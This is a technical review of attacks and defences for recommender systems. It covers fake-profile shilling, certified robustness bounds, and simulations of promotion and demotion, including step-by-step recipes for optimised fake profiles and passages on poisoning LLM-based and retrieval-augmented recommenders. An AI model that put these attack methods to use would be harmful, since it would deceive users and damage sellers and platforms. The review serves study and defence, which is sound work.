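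Both kinds of degradation are easy to notice if the service checks for them. A routine test on hidden purchases would reveal a general fall in accuracy, and engineers would probably notice a model that never finishes training. By contrast, a promoted item takes one place on a list of ten, so it displaces at most one useful recommendation per user and sometimes none.

### How much to assume the attacker knows

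Li and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the recommender. They justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They also argue that attackers can learn a service's algorithm, and even its settings, fairly easily, for instance from an insider. A defender who assumes the attacker lacks this knowledge may therefore badly underestimate the danger.

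Tang and colleagues assume that attackers know some or all of the data, but not necessarily the model. They note that much of the data is public, such as product ratings on Amazon, follows on Twitter and upvotes on Quora. Attackers who can't see the model can train a surrogate and hope that profiles designed against it also work on the real one. Tang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments with optimised profiles for using the same model as both surrogate and victim. Such experiments give something like an upper bound on the damage, which may be smaller when the two models differ.

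Full knowledge is the right assumption for a guarantee, because a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less and has the same budget. For estimating how much harm an ordinary seller could do, full knowledge is an unrealistically strong assumption. It also doesn't ensure that an experiment shows the worst case. Tang and colleagues found that earlier attackers miscalculated the effect of changing a fake rating because they ignored part of how the change alters the trained model, which made their attacks weaker than their knowledge allowed.

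A proven limit holds for every attack within a given budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it applies only to the kind of harm it measures, and researchers have mostly proved limits on harms other than promotion.

### Making raters earn their influence

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise a defence they had published the year before, called the influence limiter. It keeps an account book for each rater with respect to one target user. Whenever a rater rates an item, the recommender records how far this moved the prediction for the target user. If the target user later rates the same item, the recommender can tell whether the rater made the prediction better or worse. The limiter then restricts what the rater can do next:

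largest damage allowed on the next item = net good done so far + c/z

The designer chooses z, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate, where damage means an increase in prediction error. Each account can do at most c/z net damage, so z accounts together can do at most c, summed over all items. The guarantee holds regardless of how many raters are honest. It also gives people who want influence a reason to rate truthfully.

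But an attacker can build up influence through honest ratings and then use it all on one item. Suppose error is the squared difference between prediction and rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 and z be 100, so that a new account may do only 0.01 of damage. A seller wants to raise a bad product's prediction from 0.3 to 0.8 for a user who would rate it 0. This would increase the squared error by 0.55, from 0.09 to 0.64. If the account first rates other items honestly, and each rating reduces the error by 0.02, then after 27 ratings it may do another 0.54 of damage, for a total of 0.55. The seller can then get the desired prediction while the net damage stays at the guaranteed limit of 0.01.

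Earning that credit takes some work, since a rating that repeats information the recommender already has from others barely changes the prediction. Still, Resnick and Sami state that they limit net damage and do not try to prevent damage on any single item. Their definition also excludes promoting good products. If the user would have rated the product 1, the seller's push would have reduced the error and earned the account more credit.

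The limiter counts only the immediate effect of each rating. A false rating may also distort later predictions, after other people's ratings arrive, and Resnick and Sami consider this a serious gap because attackers can often work out such effects in advance. The limiter also makes the recommender ignore some of the information in honest newcomers' ratings. The information lost per honest rater grows with log(z/c). With c at 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami prove that any defence with the same guarantee must lose information of this order in the worst case. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard all the information in its users' ratings.

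### A limit on average distortion

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, take a different approach. They ask how much false data can change the predictions for a user who has already rated h items, when a share r of all profiles is fake. For a class of recommenders they call linear, the answer is

average distortion ≤ (1/h) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The proof takes only a few steps. Let P(x | Y) be the probability that the recommender gives to a user's h ratings, x, after learning from the honest data Y, and let Z be the fake data. A linear recommender mixes what it would learn from each:

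P(x | Y, Z) = (1 − r) × P(x | Y) + r × P(x | Z)

The last term can't be negative, so the mixture is always at least (1 − r) × P(x | Y). The logarithm of P(x | Y) / P(x | Y, Z) is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)). Averaging this logarithm over users who behave as the honest data predict gives the total distortion across all h ratings, and dividing by h gives the bound.

The total stays capped as the user's history grows, so the average shrinks. Each rating helps show whether the user resembles the honest profiles or the fake ones, and the recommender gives more weight to the group the user resembles. On a 0-to-1 scale, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a prediction is at most the square root of half the bound. If 10% of profiles are fake and the user has rated 22 items, this limit is 0.049. A service that correctly predicts likes and dislikes 80% of the time would therefore still be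 right at least 75% of the time. If half the profiles are fake, the user needs 139 ratings for a similar guarantee.

Nearest-neighbour recommenders have no such protection. Van Roy and Yan give an example where honest users all like odd-numbered items and dislike even-numbered ones, but leave some pairs unrated. For each honest profile, the attacker makes a fake one that copies its ratings and fills the gaps with wrong ratings. However many items a new user rates, a third of the nearest neighbours are wrong about the next odd-numbered one. The typical change stays at 0.236, whereas the linear bound drops below that after seven ratings. Van Roy and Yan also tested recommenders on Netflix ratings from 4,000 users, with fake profiles making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The nearest-neighbour recommender exceeded the bound by a wide margin, while one linear recommender and one that becomes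 linear as its data grow stayed within it.

The bound holds even if the attackers know all the honest data and coordinate their ratings. But most of the distortion can still fall on a user's first few predictions, so newcomers have little protection. It can also fall on a single product. Van Roy and Yan acknowledge that they guarantee nothing about individual products, and doubt that a useful limit on the worst-affected product is always achievable.

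A simple attack shows how this can happen. Take a linear recommender that looks up all stored profiles matching a user's history and predicts from the share of them that liked the target. The attacker copies honest profiles in full and changes only the rating of the target, to "liked". The user hasn't rated the target, so the fake profiles match the user's history exactly as often as the honest ones do, however long it gets. If a share p of the matching honest users liked the target, the prediction becomes

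(1 − r) × p + r = p + r × (1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and 10% of profiles fake, the prediction rises to 0.37. If the last item on the user's list scores 0.35, the target item replaces it. The bound still holds because only one prediction has changed, and its effect is averaged over the whole history. The fake accounts' ratings never conflict with the user's own, so the recommender has no evidence against them.

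### How much of a list survives

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee about recommendation lists instead of predictions. At least v of the K items on a user's list will remain after an attack with up to z fake accounts, whatever those accounts rate. This holds even if the attacker knows every genuine rating, the algorithm and its parameters, and even if each fake account rates the entire catalogue.

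PORE draws many random samples of users and trains a separate recommender on each. The main experiments use 100,000 recommenders, and each votes for one item for every user in its sample. PORE then recommends the items with the most votes to each user. If a sample contains no fake accounts, its recommender votes as it would have without the attack. For each user, PORE works out the fewest votes that the original items could keep and the most that other items could gain, and uses these to compute v. When there is no attack, voting has little effect on accuracy. On MovieLens-100k, 33.3% of the recommended films were among those the user had rated in the hidden test data, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender trained on all users.

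A similar guarantee already existed for classifiers, but it is weak when applied to recommender systems. Jia and colleagues explain that the older proof treats each item separately, although a user has many suitable items. On a data set of ten million ratings, the older guarantee fell to zero after a single fake account was added. PORE does better because it accounts for the fact that unsuitable items must share the votes they gain.

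Even so, the guarantee weakens quickly as fake accounts are added. With samples of 200 users from MovieLens-100k, about 79% of the samples contain no fake account if there is one in the data, and about 9% if there are ten. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) tested PORE on the same data set and measured the share of a ten-item list guaranteed to match films the user had rated but that were withheld for testing. It was 20.3% with no fake accounts, 5.6% with three and 1.5% with ten. The paper's own method, which assumes that each fake account rates at most ten items, reached 8.1% with three accounts and 1.8% with ten. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so a low one means that the proof cannot rule out a bad outcome, not that anyone has found an attack that causes one.

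The guarantee leaves K − v places open on each list. Even under an excellent guarantee, where every user keeps nine of the original ten items, an attacker could put one target item on every list and raise its hit ratio from 0 to 100%. The target could also rank first on every list, because the guarantee covers which items are on the list but not their order.

Jia and colleagues leave promotion to future work, where they would like to prove a limit on how many genuine users see the target. Their existing theorem applies to any chosen set of items, so it can be used to check whether all ten places must go to items other than the target. With samples of 200 users and one vote per sample, it cannot guarantee this, even against one fake account. About 21% of the samples that contain a given user also contain the fake account, and the proof must cover the case where they all vote for the target.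 The remaining 79% of votes, split evenly among ten items, give each only 7.9%, which is less than the target could receive. To exclude the target, the samples would have to shrink to 86 users or fewer. Against ten fake accounts, they could contain only about nine users, too few to learn much about anyone's taste. If each sample voted for ten items instead of one, larger samples would work, but only if recommenders trained on different people agreed on nearly the whole list.

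The same voting scheme protects better against demotion than against promotion. Eleven items can't all have more than one eleventh of the votes, so an item that keeps more than 9.1% must stay in the top ten. A rival's product with 12% of a user's votes before the attack keeps at least 9.5% after one fake account joins, so it can't be pushed out. Demotion is harder because the attacker would have to lift many other items above the product, whereas an attacker promoting a target can concentrate every vote on one item.

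### A guarantee against entering the list

For edited text, there is a definition that addresses promotion directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, consider a search engine that ranks documents for a query. They call the ranking certified top-K robust if no document below K-th place can enter the top K, whichever of its words an attacker replaces, up to a limit of R:

rank(x′) > K for every document x below K-th place and every version x′ that differs from x in at most R words

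To meet this standard, Liu and colleagues score each document many times with different random words hidden and average the results, so a few planted words are often hidden. The definition is sound, but the printed proof wrongly multiplies the limit on how far a score can rise by the probability of one particular pattern of hidden words, which makes the limit far too small. The method may still help in practice, but the proof doesn't establish the claimed robustness.

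A recommender that reads product descriptions could adopt the same definition for sellers who edit their own listings. It would have to assume that all other scores stay fixed, and fake profiles would violate that assumption because they can change many items' scores at once. The definition also does not cover items already on the list. A seller could still move an item from tenth place to first, which leaves the hit ratio unchanged but more than triples the item's exposure from that list.

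## Simulations of predicted score against place in the list

Most of the evidence on attacks comes from simulations. A researcher trains a recommender on ratings from a real service, adds fake profiles, retrains it and compares the results. The researcher can look up every user's scores and lists, which someone attacking a live service can't do. An early simulation measured scores and lists separately, and some of its attacks hardly moved the average score but changed the lists a lot.

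### Twenty-two target films

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. The data set held 999,799 ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, by 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They chose 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles. Each profile gave all 22 targets 5 stars to promote them, or 1 star to demote them.

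The fake profiles also rated every other film in the catalogue. "Random" profiles gave these films random ratings centred on 3.6 stars, the average for the whole site. "Average" profiles gave each film a random rating centred on that film's own average, which anyone could see on MovieLens. Average profiles look more like genuine users, so they should have more influence.

Lam and Riedl attacked two nearest-neighbour recommenders, a user-based one that compares people and an item-based one that compares films. Each used the 20 closest matches. They ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of two recommenders, two kinds of profile, two goals and three attack sizes.

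### Expected top-N occupancy

To measure the effect on lists, Lam and Riedl introduced expected top-N occupancy, the average number of target items on a user's list of N items when ties are broken at random. They set N at 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

In their example of tie-breaking, the list holds five films, the attacker's targets are E and F, and one user's best predicted scores are B 5.0, E 4.9, D 4.7, and then A, C and F at 4.5 each. E is certain to be on the list and counts as 1. A, C and F are tied for the last two places, so F gets one of them in two out of three random orders and counts as 0.67. The occupancy for this user is therefore 1.67. Ties matter because a recommender may predict a full 5 stars for more films than the list can hold.

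Average occupancy equals the hit ratio for a single target without ties, and the sum of the hit ratios for 22 targets. Before any attack, occupancy was 0.57 for the user-based recommender and 0.24 for the item-based one. A list of 40 films drawn at random from the catalogue would contain 0.26 targets on average, so the recommenders rarely suggested these films.

The table shows the effects of 100 fake profiles. The last column gives the rise in mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on data hidden from the recommender.

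| Recommender | Goal | Profiles | Mean change in score | Occupancy | Change in occupancy | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Promotion | Random | +0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-based | Promotion | Average | +1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| User-based | Demotion | Random | −0.76 | 0.57 → 0.39 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-based | Demotion | Average | −0.96 | 0.57 → 0.14 | −75% | 0.023 |
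| Item-based | Promotion | Random | +0.07 | 0.24 → 0.79 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Promotion | Average | +0.47 | 0.24 → 0.52 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Item-based | Demotion | Random | +0.09 | 0.24 → 1.04 | +333% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Demotion | Average | −0.36 | 0.24 → 0.07 | −71% | 0.014 |

The user-based recommender was very easy to manipulate. After the strongest promotion attack, more than half of the 22 targets were on a typical user's list.

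### Where score and rank disagree

On the item-based recommender, average profiles raised the targets' scores about seven times as much as random profiles did, but increased occupancy only half as much. Going from 25 to 100 average profiles increased the mean rise in score from 0.36 to 0.47 but reduced the gain in occupancy from 158% to 117%. Similarly, adding more random profiles to demote films on the user-based recommender increased the mean fall in score from 0.42 to 0.76, but the cut in occupancy shrank from 39% to 32%.

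The lists can change a lot while the mean predicted score barely moves, because only a few user-film pairs need to change. When random profiles promoted the targets on the item-based recommender, occupancy rose by 0.55 films per user. With 22 targets, that is 2.5% of all user-target pairs. If the score for each of those pairs had risen by 2 stars and no other score had moved, the mean would have risen by only 0.05. Average profiles, by contrast, could raise scores moderately for most users and still leave many targets short of the top 40.

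One attack backfired on the item-based recommender. Random profiles that gave the target films 1 star made those films appear on more than four times as many lists. Lam and Riedl didn't know why, but in small test cases they found that pushing an item down for some users could push it up for others.

Such reversals are possible because an item-based recommender predicts a user's rating from that user's own past ratings. Fake profiles can only change which films count as similar to the target and how much weight each gets. Suppose the target's similarity is 0.6 to a romance and 0.2 to a war film. Someone who gave the romance 5 stars and the war film 1 gets a prediction of (0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.8, or 4. Someone with the opposite tastes gets 2. If fake profiles swap the two similarities, the predictions swap too. The mean of the two predictions is still 3, but the film has lost one potential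 viewer and gained another. If war fans outnumber romance fans, an attack meant to demote the film would promote it instead.

Lam and Riedl also tried an older measure called power of attack, the share of target predictions that an attack fails to move to the end of the scale. Every promotion attack on the item-based recommender at least doubled the targets' occupancy, but scored 0.999 or 1 on this measure, which indicates almost complete failure, because that recommender rarely predicts a full 5 stars. Both kinds of demotion attack on the same recommender scored about 0.95, although average profiles reduced the targets' occupancy and random profiles increased it.

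Which films were most open to attack also depended on the measure. On the user-based recommender, a film's number of ratings was strongly related to how much promotion changed its occupancy, but only weakly related to how far its predicted score moved. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote by occupancy. A film's average rating was related to the change in its score on both recommenders, but not to the change in its occupancy on either.

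Lam and Riedl called the overall evidence on whether attacks affect scores and lists differently "mixed", which seems right. In most of the 24 experiments, both measures moved in the same direction. They diverged mainly with the item-based recommender, where the starting occupancy was so low that a gain of half a film per list was a rise of more than 200%.

More recent data also show predicted score and place in the list diverging. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares seven promotion attacks on Amazon ratings, including one in which a language model plays each fake customer. On pet supplies, with a matrix factorisation recommender, an older method, the segmented attack, raised the target's score the least, by 0.87, but had the highest hit ratio, 11.6%. The language-model attack raised the score by 1.03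 and had a hit ratio of 9.3%. The segmented attack gives random other products the lowest rating, which probably helps the target by pulling its competitors down. Against a neural recommender on the same data, though, the segmented attack came last on both measures.

If a service displays its predicted scores, a shift in those scores can also influence later ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people adjusted their own ratings towards a manipulated prediction. Those ratings then affect the predictions for other users.

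### Why accuracy checks miss these attacks

The mean absolute error never rose by more than 0.023 stars in the 24 experiments, partly because the 22 targets had only 10,010 ratings between them, about 1% of the total. If an attack shifted every prediction for those films by 1.3 stars, and the whole shift counted as error, the average over all films would rise by only 0.013. The actual rise for the strongest promotion attack was 0.019, so the fake profiles probably disturbed some other predictions too. An attack on a single film would be even harder to detect from the average error. If the film had 100 ratings, an error of 4 stars on each would add only 0.0004.

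The error is also measured on films that users have chosen to watch and rate, whereas an attacker promotes a film to users who haven't seen it. If the attacker puts an obscure film on thousands of users' lists, the test will contain almost nothing that could reveal the mistake until some of those users watch and rate the film.

Lam and Riedl concluded that they had too little evidence to say whether operators could detect attacks this way. Some attacks increased error by as much as the differences researchers report as significant when comparing algorithms. An operator who watched the error closely might notice a sudden jump, but wouldn't learn from it which films were under attack. Gu and colleagues likewise found that most attacks on recommenders that use only ratings had a limited effect on accuracy.

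These attacks would have been easy to detect by other means. The average genuine user had rated 134 films, while every fake profile had rated 3,404. A hundred fake profiles made up only 1.3% of accounts but added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the genuine users together. Lam and Riedl made the profiles this large on purpose, because their user-based recommender gives less weight to people who have few rated films in common, and earlier attacks with short profiles had failed for that reason. Their results therefore show what crude but very large profiles can do. An attacker who tried to look normal would probably have achieved less with the same number of accounts.

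They also advised services to prefer item-based recommenders, which had resisted promotion much better. But Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating accuracy and robustness impacts of power user attacks*, found that these recommenders were vulnerable when an attacker promoted several targets at once using profiles built around especially influential items.

### Searching for profiles that remove one film

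Christakopoulou and Banerjee tested their computer search for fake profiles on matrix factorisation, using MovieLens-100k. They began with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to make up profiles and one to distinguish them from genuine ones. Because they used a type of network designed for images, they arranged each profile's 1,682 possible ratings as an image of 29 by 58 pixels.

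They took 64 of the resulting profiles, about 6% of all accounts, and adjusted the ratings step by step. At each step they estimated the slope of the goal by trial:

slope ≈ (1/a) × Σ (f(Z + a × D) − f(Z)) × D, summed over trial directions D

Z is the table of fake ratings, f(Z) is the value of the attacker's goal after retraining on Z, and a is the size of the trial change. For the attacks on single films, they used five directions, so each step took six short rounds of retraining. They then moved Z in the direction that lowered f(Z), rounded the ratings to whole stars and repeated this up to 21 times.

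The attacker first tried to lower one film's score for one user. The score fell for 68 of 70 films, each paired with a random user. Next, the attacker tried to move the top film on a user's list out of first place, which worked for 134 of 135 users. In a separate run with a stricter goal, the top film left the top ten for 53 of 55 users. In one case, the score of *A Little Princess* fell fairly steadily, but the film kept first place until the 17th step and was out of the top ten two steps later.

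This is direct evidence of demotion, since it measures the list itself. But the attacker used 64 accounts to change one person's list, could query the recommender for predicted scores, and knew how it was trained and how genuine ratings were distributed. The evidence that the profiles looked realistic is also weaker than it may seem. Christakopoulou and Banerjee compared the spread of fake and genuine ratings for each film, counting "not rated" as one of the values. About 94% of the possible ratings in this data set are missing, so two sets of profiles can look very similar mainly because most films are unrated in both.

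### Lowering a film's score for everyone

Lowering a film's average score across all the users who hadn't rated it was much harder. Christakopoulou and Banerjee tried this with 29 films, aiming to lower each average by one star. They succeeded for only six films, and for another six the average stayed the same or rose.

The next simulated attack targeted only the user with the highest predicted score for the film. For *The Joy Luck Club*, this lowered the mean predicted score by only 0.48 across all users, but by 8 for the five most likely viewers and by more than 2 for the 80 most likely. The mean rose by nearly 6 for the five users who had been predicted to like the film least.

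A simplified recommender shows how a film can drop off users' lists while its mean predicted score stays the same. Suppose the predicted score is 3 plus the product of two numbers, one for how much the user likes sad films and one for how sad the film is. Four users have the numbers 1.5, 1, −1 and −1.5, and the film has 1, so its scores are 4.5, 4, 2 and 1.5. If an attacker lowers the film's number to 0.2, the scores become 3.3, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.7. The mean is 3 before and after. But if a film needs a score of 3.8 to make a user's list, this film was on two lists before the attack and is on none after it.

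But the attacker can lower the film's number too far. At −1, the scores become 1.5, 2, 4 and 4.5, and the film is back on two lists. This time the lists belong to the users least likely to enjoy it, which may hurt its reputation, but its hit ratio is the same as before the attack. This could have happened with *The Joy Luck Club*, whose scores rose so much among the least interested users. Christakopoulou and Banerjee give only score changes for that experiment, so it isn't clear how many lists the film left or joined.

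The direction of these changes is believable, since it follows from how the model computes scores, but their size is little guide to what would happen in a well-tuned service. A fall of 8 is impossible on a scale of 1 to 5, but nothing in this recommender keeps its predictions within the scale. In a later experiment on groups of films, some predictions had reached 6.53 before any attack. For the user under attack, the films with the highest predicted scores fell by more than 60 on average, and those with the lowest rose by about 70, so the model was no longer making sensible predictions for that person. Christakopoulou and Banerjee had set only a very small penalty on large numbers in the vectors, and the predictions would probably have changed much less with a stronger one.

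### Whether demotion is harder than promotion

Demotion with fake profiles is probably harder against popular items, which a rival would most want to demote. The evidence doesn't show that demotion is harder in general.

In Lam and Riedl's simulations on the user-based recommender, demotion attacks moved predicted scores only somewhat less than promotion attacks did. With 100 average profiles, the target films' scores rose by 1.30 or fell by 0.96. With random profiles, they rose by 0.83 or fell by 0.76. The films' average ratings centred on about 3.1 stars, close to the middle of the scale, so scores had roughly equal room to move either way. Occupancy is a less fair comparison. It rose by 1,918% and fell by 75%, but a fall can't exceed 100%, and the films were on so few lists that demotion had little to remove.

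*Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) reports similar results. It measures the change in score as a share of the largest possible change, which is fairer than prediction shift because a film at 2 stars can lose only one star, while a film at 5 can lose four. In one setting, fake profiles lowered a film's predicted rating within a chosen cluster of users by about 85% of the distance to 1 star. Attacks that promoted a film followed much the same pattern.

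Fake ratings shift a popular item's score less than an obscure item's. A hundred 1-star ratings would lower the plain average of Lam and Riedl's most-rated target, which has 2,654 ratings, by just 0.10, but would lower the average of a target with 17 ratings from 3.24 to 1.33. The gap may be smaller in nearest-neighbour recommenders, which use only some of the ratings, but a popular item still has more genuine ratings to offset the fake ones. An attacker promoting an item can choose an obscure one, and usually wants to, but an attacker demoting a bestseller doesn't have that option. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) accounts for popularity by targeting the best-rated film among those with at least 50 ratings and setting the number of fake profiles at 10% to 20% of the target's own ratings. For a film with 2,654 ratings, 20% would mean about 530 accounts.

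Most recent work on fake profiles tests only promotion, so it does little to settle the matter. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* lists demotion as an attacker's goal but does not cover it, and *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* measures only whether the target appears in people's lists. Promotion can also backfire, as Lam and Riedl's demotion attack did. In the experiments in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, some older methods for promoting unpopular items made one recommender suggest them less.

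Two studies from 2025 test both goals by editing the text about films, with opposite results. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, changed the tags on films in a recommender that uses a language model, trying to promote obscure films and demote popular ones at the same time. They found demotion feasible and promotion very difficult. When they picked tags to suit each film, a measure of how strongly the lists favoured popular films fell by 2% in one test and by about a third in another, where a language model had first written fuller descriptions and tags. The obscure films became less prominent, and films of middling popularity sometimes benefited although they were not targets for promotion. Applying the same pool of tags to all films often made the popular ones more prominent.

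*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who rewrites up to a tenth of a film's description to promote or demote the film. The paper concludes that both work, but its figures don't support this for demotion. Popular films moved down in only 2 of 18 comparisons, and only slightly, for example from an average place of 5.72 to 5.87. Obscure films moved up in 9 of 18. The average places, around 25 in lists of 50, suggest that the measure covers only the lists where a film still appears. If so, a film that dropped out of a list wouldn't count as demoted, and the figures could understate the effect.

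Demotion may also be harder to undo. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulates a non-personalised site with 50 items, where everyone sees the same average ratings. Most users prefer to review items with high displayed averages. One malicious reviewer gives the worst item the top rating and the best item the lowest. If the best item has five honest reviews averaging 4.6, its displayed average drops to 4.0, and fewer people then review it. The attack was most damaging where honest reviews were scarce, and it was especially effective at promoting the bad item. The simulation was then extended with contrarian users, who prefer to review items with low averages. A moderate share of them limited the rise of the bad item, but did less to return the good one to the top.

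## Simulations of promotion with optimised fake profiles

In 2004, Lam and Riedl tested fake profiles built to a fixed recipe, treating every user as an equally good customer. Researchers then looked for ways to reach only likely buyers. Later, they formulated promotion as an optimisation problem and used a computer to choose which items each fake account should rate.

### Promoting an item to likely buyers

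*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of Eve, who has written a fantasy book for children and would rather have it recommended to Harry Potter fans than to readers of gardening books. Suppose a bookshop has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 are fantasy fans, and that 5% of the fans who see Eve's book buy it, compared with 0.1% of the other customers who see it. An attack that puts the book on the recommendation lists of 300 fans only sells 15 copies. An attack that reaches 10% of the fans and 10% of the other customers sells three or four. The second attack earns Eve far less, although its hit ratio is higher (10% against 3%).

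Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack for someone like Eve. Each fake profile gives the top rating to the target and to a few items the intended audience likes, and the lowest rating to other items. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual's tastes, since a public list of classic horror films is enough to target horror fans.

The low ratings matter because an item-based recommender compares two films using the people who rated both, and measures each rating from that person's own average. A fake profile that gives 5 stars to the target and three horror films, and 1 star to 96 other films, has an average of 1.16, so its ratings for the target and the horror films are each 3.84 above average. The profile therefore adds 3.84 × 3.84, or about 14.7, to the sum that makes the target similar to each horror film. If it had given the other 96 films 3.6 stars each, it would have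 added only 1.8.

Mobasher and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-100k, targeting everyone who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. With about ten fake profiles, equal to 1% of the user base, the hit ratio was much higher among these horror fans than among all users. The effect grew as the audience's tastes became more specific, but it was already strong for people who liked only two of the five films.

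A follow-up by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006), *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, reports that ten profiles raised the target's predicted score by 0.6 stars for the horror fans. The average shift over all users was unremarkable, so an operator who monitored only that average could easily miss the attack. Williams and colleagues used the profile length that worked best for each attack, so ten profiles of another length would probably have less effect.

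### Letting the computer choose the ratings

Fang and colleagues aim directly at the hit ratio over all genuine users. Their attacker builds the fake profiles one at a time:

1. Choose the 400 genuine users who most influence the target's predicted scores.
2. Start a fake profile whose ratings can take any value between zero and the maximum, with a penalty that keeps most of them small.
3. Measure success with a smooth stand-in for the hit ratio, counting only the 400 chosen users.
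4. Estimate how a small change in each rating would affect that measure, adjust the ratings and repeat.
5. Keep the 20 items with the largest ratings. Give the target the top rating and each of the 20 a random rating near its own average.
6. Add the finished profile to the data and start on the next.

The search therefore determines which items the account rates, but not the final ratings. The random ratings in step 5 help the account pass as a normal user.

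For step 1, the attacker could delete each user's ratings in turn and retrain, but this would take too long. Fang and colleagues instead use an influence function, which estimates the effect of deleting one rating:

change in a score ≈ (1/E) × (slope of the score) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the training loss on that rating)

E is the number of ratings, and both slopes are with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how firmly the data constrain the parameters. A user's influence is the sum of the sizes of these changes over that user's ratings. Fang and colleagues prove that picking users one by one achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible influence. But they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, which ignores any interaction between users. Under that definition, the 400 users with the largest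 influences are exactly the best choice.

In step 4, the attacker needs to know how an item's vector responds to the fake rating. If training has converged, the response is

(λI + Σ xxᵀ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ z

where z is the fake user's vector, the sum runs over the vectors x of genuine users who rated the item, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the penalty that training puts on large numbers. Suppose each vector is a single number equal to 1, and λ is 1 too. If 20 genuine users rated the item, raising the fake rating by one star moves the item's vector by 1/22, or 0.045. If 2,000 did, it moves by only 0.0005. An obscure item is therefore much easier to move.

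Fang and colleagues ran the attack on ratings of 25,229 businesses by 11,534 users of Yelp, the review site. They averaged the hit ratios for lists of ten over ten random targets. The table compares their attack with an older one by Li and colleagues, which tries to shift predictions in general and makes its fake profiles resemble those of normal users.

| Fake accounts | Older attack | Fang and colleagues' attack | The same, after a detector removes suspects |
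|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 35 (0.3%) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| 58 (0.5%) | 17.6% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| 115 (1%) | 41.0% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| 346 (3%) | 51.3% | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| 577 (5%) | 64.3% | 68.1% | 45.0% |

With 58 fake accounts, the target went from about 17 users' lists to about 2,600, a 150-fold increase. The increase is so large mainly because the target started on almost no lists. The older attack produced a 117-fold increase with the same number of accounts. Optimising for the hit ratio helped most when there were few accounts. It more than doubled the older attack's result with 35 accounts but added only 6% with 577. Yelp businesses in this data set have 20 ratings on average, so 58 fake top ratings would usually outnumber all the genuine ones.

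Counting only influential users made little difference. With 58 accounts on Yelp, an attacker who counted all genuine users did slightly better, at 23.0%. On Amazon music ratings, an attacker who counted only the 400 influential users reached 15.2%, compared with 13.6% for one who counted all genuine users.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the attack still works against a service that removes suspicious accounts. This is fair for the larger attacks, but the detector removed about four fifths of the effect when the attack used 58 accounts. However, they had trained the detector on 800 fake profiles made by the same attack, and a real service would rarely have so many labelled examples of an attack that was new to it.

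### The missing part of the slope

An attacker who improves a profile step by step needs to know which way to change each rating. Tang and colleagues found that earlier attackers had worked this out incorrectly. The fake data F can affect the goal directly, and also through the parameters θ* that the recommender learns from that data. The full chain rule has a term for each:

slope of Goal = ∂Goal/∂F + (∂Goal/∂θ*) × (∂θ*/∂F)

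According to Tang and colleagues, earlier studies used only the first term. In ordinary matrix factorisation this term is zero, because a predicted score is the product of a user vector and an item vector and contains no ratings. The fake data therefore affects the score only through training.

The earlier attackers got a usable gradient by writing the item vectors as a function of the ratings and treating that function as part of the prediction. Fang and colleagues' calculation lets the item vectors respond to a fake rating but holds the genuine users' vectors fixed, so it captures only part of the effect of retraining.

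Ignoring how a fake rating changes the user's vector can reverse the direction in which the rating should be changed. Suppose a user's vector is the single number 1 and the target's is 2, so the score is their product, 2. Raising one fake rating slightly would increase the target's number at a rate of 0.10 and lower the user's at a rate of 0.06. If the user's number is treated as fixed, the score appears to rise at a rate of 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. The true rate is 1 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.06 = −0.02, so lowering the rating slightly would raise the score.

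To compute the full slope, Tang and colleagues record every step of the surrogate model's training and trace the effects backwards. If step l changes the parameters from θ(l−1) to θ(l), the slope is

Σ (∂Goal/∂θ(l)) × (∂θ(l)/∂F), summed over the training steps

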